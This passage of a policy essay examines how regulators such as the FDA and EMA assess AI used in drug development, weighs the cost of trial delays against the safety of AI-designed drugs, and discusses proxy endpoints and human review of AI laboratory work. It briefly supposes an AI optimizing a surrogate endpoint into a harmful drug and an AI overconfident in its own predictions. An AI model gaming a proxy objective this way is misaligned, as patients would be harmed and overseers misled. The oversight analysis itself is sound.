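Regulators have begun to address AI as a source of evidence. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, covers AI models whose output helps show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. The sponsor defines the question, describes the model's role in answering it and assesses the risk of a wrong answer. It then plans and runs tests of the model, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

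The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In the FDA's first example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The sponsor now wants an AI to decide who can safely go home. The risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and, if the AI is wrong, someone could have the reaction at home. In the other example, an AI checks how full the vials of a drug are. A mistake would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the risk is medium.

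This is similar to using an impact measure to decide which actions need approval, but the FDA assesses the consequences of a mistake rather than the size of the change. A cure therefore wouldn't count as risky merely because it would save millions of people. The assessment also gives sponsors a reason to add an independent check, which lowers the risk.

The guidance has large gaps as a constraint on a medical agent. It excludes drug discovery, and it covers the reliability of an AI's answers rather than what the AI may do to obtain them. It also isn't binding, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it was unclear how quickly the agency's plans for AI would advance after changes in its leadership.

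In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for a clearly defined role for each AI, traceable records of its data and regular checks after it enters use. It also calls for testing the complete system, including how people work with the AI. Such tests could reveal reviewers who approve everything. The principles are very general, and Bleifer notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (2026) that they aren't formal guidance but do indicate what later rules may contain. The European Union's AI law won't make up for this, because its requirements for high-risk systems don't cover most uses of AI in developing medicines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

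An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 comes closer to the problem, as it covers AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using outside tools. It proposes to judge their risk partly by how independently they act. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains that the FDA is also considering whether to test such systems somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors. But the paper concerns medical devices, such as software that advises or treats patients, and the FDA has only asked for comments on it.

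None of these documents sets rules for an AI that plans experiments or runs a laboratory. A human sponsor would still need the usual permissions to test a drug on people. Before that stage, whether anyone reviewed the AI's actions would depend largely on the laboratory using it.

### The cost of delay

More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. If a new drug could prevent 1% of these deaths, each week of delay would result in about 1,900 avoidable deaths. These deaths attract less attention than injuries in a trial because nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved.

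Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to produce many more drugs, and much better ones. He wants regulators to approve the most promising faster and warns them against "excessive skepticism". A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose a year-long trial delays a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year if it works. If it doesn't work, 10,000 people will die during that year because they took it instead of an existing treatment. With today's 10% success rate, releasing the drug at once would be expected to cost 4,000 lives:

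0.1 × 50,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −4,000

In this example, immediate release would save 20,000 lives if the success rate were 50%. It becomes worthwhile at about 17%, and a moderate improvement in drug design would be enough to reach that rate.

But the calculation covers only one year. Without a trial, doctors might not find out that a drug had failed, and patients would keep taking it. The calculation also requires a known success rate, and a company's AI could be as overconfident about its drugs as the AI in the off-switch game was about its plans. Regulators would need a record of how often the AI's earlier predictions had come true, which means running trials first.

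Teslo objects that better drugs don't make trials faster. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is a good test of this because experiments on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work. About 84% of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. The osteoporosis trials still need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and take three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone. A trial can cost up to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

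Teslo and Amodei want better surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that predict whether patients will benefit. A trial could save years by measuring bone density instead of waiting for fractures. But a surrogate is also a proxy objective. An AI that searched millions of compounds for the largest increase in bone density might find one that made bones denser but more brittle. Regulators might therefore need to test a surrogate again before relying on it for drugs designed by an AI, even if it worked well for drugs designed by people.

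Teslo also wants faster early trials, modelled on Australia's. Most early trials there need only an ethics committee's approval. The sponsor notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trial. Industry leaders told her informally that patients there get their first doses about twice as quickly as in the United States, though this is weak evidence. Her proposal would expose no more people at each stage, so it should reduce safety less than skipping a phase would. Judging by TGN1412, a second review of the same evidence may also add little. But TGN1412 was the sort of unfamiliar drug for which the Duff group wanted more expert advice, and Teslo would let the FDA intervene in high-risk cases such as new gene therapies.

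In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), Emilia Javorsky questions whether more intelligence would bring a cure much sooner. She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a slower and safer approach to AI. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that more than 90% of cancer treatments that work in mice fail in people. AI can suggest more drugs, but it can't create more patients to test them on or shorten a five-year follow-up. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeeded because scientists had spent decades building a database of known shapes, and nobody has a comparable database for cancer. She also points out that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days by some estimates, while the number of new treatments has hardly risen. That comparison is less convincing, because more published papers aren't the same as more intelligence.

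Her argument doesn't show that faster discovery is worthless. Suppose human researchers would find a cure in 2080 and an AI could find it in 2035. If trials take ten years either way, patients still get the cure 45 years earlier. Javorsky's strongest answer is that the AI may be unable to find the cure without data from human trials, in which case slow trials delay the discovery too. AI could also save lives without discovering a drug. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) notes that nearly all breast cancer patients survive for five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, compared with about a third if they find it afterwards. An AI that reads scans could help doctors find it earlier without being able to order chemicals or run experiments.

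Requiring approval for an AI's riskiest laboratory work would add little delay if trials and data are the main limits on progress, since a month's review is short compared with years of trials. If discovery is the main limit, the same review could hold up thousands of experiments and delay the cure by much longer. Reviewing whole research plans instead of single experiments would reduce this delay.

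Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer reports that she would still wait longer for a cure if that allowed a more careful approach to AI. A patient with six months to live might reasonably choose differently. Expanded access makes some allowance for such patients by letting seriously ill people take an unapproved drug outside a trial if they have no good alternative and their doctor, the company and the regulator agree.
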